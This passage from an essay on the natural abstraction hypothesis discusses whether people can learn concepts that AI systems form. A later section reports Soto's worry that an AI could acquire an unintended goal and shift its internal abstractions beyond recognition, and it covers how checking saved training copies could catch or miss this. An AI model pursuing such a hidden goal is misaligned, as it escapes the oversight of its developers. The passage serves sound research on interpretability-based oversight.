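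When people have the data but not the concept, a translation exists because they can in principle calculate the category from what they already observe, but it may be too complicated to remember or apply. The theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation only under its conditions, and doesn't specify how long the translation will take to learn. The grandmasters had only a few hours' worth of puzzles, and still missed about half of the new ones.

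People cannot apply a concept unaided if it depends on data they lack, however well it is explained to them. An electronic nose records how a set of gas sensors responds over time, and it may distinguish two samples that smell the same to everybody. People can still learn what the distinction predicts, for instance that one sample of milk will spoil sooner. They can also read the instrument to find out which sample is which, which gives them shared data to learn from.

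A lack of computing power is harder to make up for. A computer can report the answer, as AlphaFold does, but people who rely on that answer have not learned the rule behind it. They may have to settle for a simpler rule that is right most of the time. Wentworth's claim that people can learn almost any natural abstraction is therefore most plausible if "people" includes their instruments and computers, and if knowing what a concept is for counts as having it.

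### Goals that change during training

Even a good translation can go out of date while an AI system is still learning. Soto raised this problem with Wentworth's plan to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct what it does. Soto was less worried about differences in sensors, because developers can choose the data and tasks. But a system might acquire an unintended goal, such as one about tiny patterns of molecules. Its abstractions might then change to serve that goal, and could be unrecognisable by the time anyone looked inside.

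Soto suggested that developers could check the abstractions throughout training to notice such a change as it began. This would fail if abstractions were so sensitive to goals that developers needed a trillion checks, but Soto guessed that abstractions are not that sensitive. Soto was also hopeful that if training on ordinary human-scale tasks gives a system ordinary concepts, the system may have trouble forming a strange goal, or may pursue one so badly that further training removes it.

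Wentworth answered that people could learn the new concepts too. Frequent checks would help, because someone who understands the previous version only has to learn what changed. Schut and colleagues already used such differences when they compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training.

Developers may not need many checks either. Suppose they save copies of the system as it learns and find a strange concept in the final one. If the concept stayed once it appeared, they could find the first copy that has it by checking the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Twenty checks are enough for a million copies, and forty for a trillion.

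This only works if somebody notices the strange concept, and a check for only familiar concepts could miss it. The change may also be abrupt. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata, a different method suddenly became better once the computing budget passed a certain size. If something similar happened during training, two neighbouring copies could have very different concepts, and knowing the earlier ones would help little in learning the later ones.
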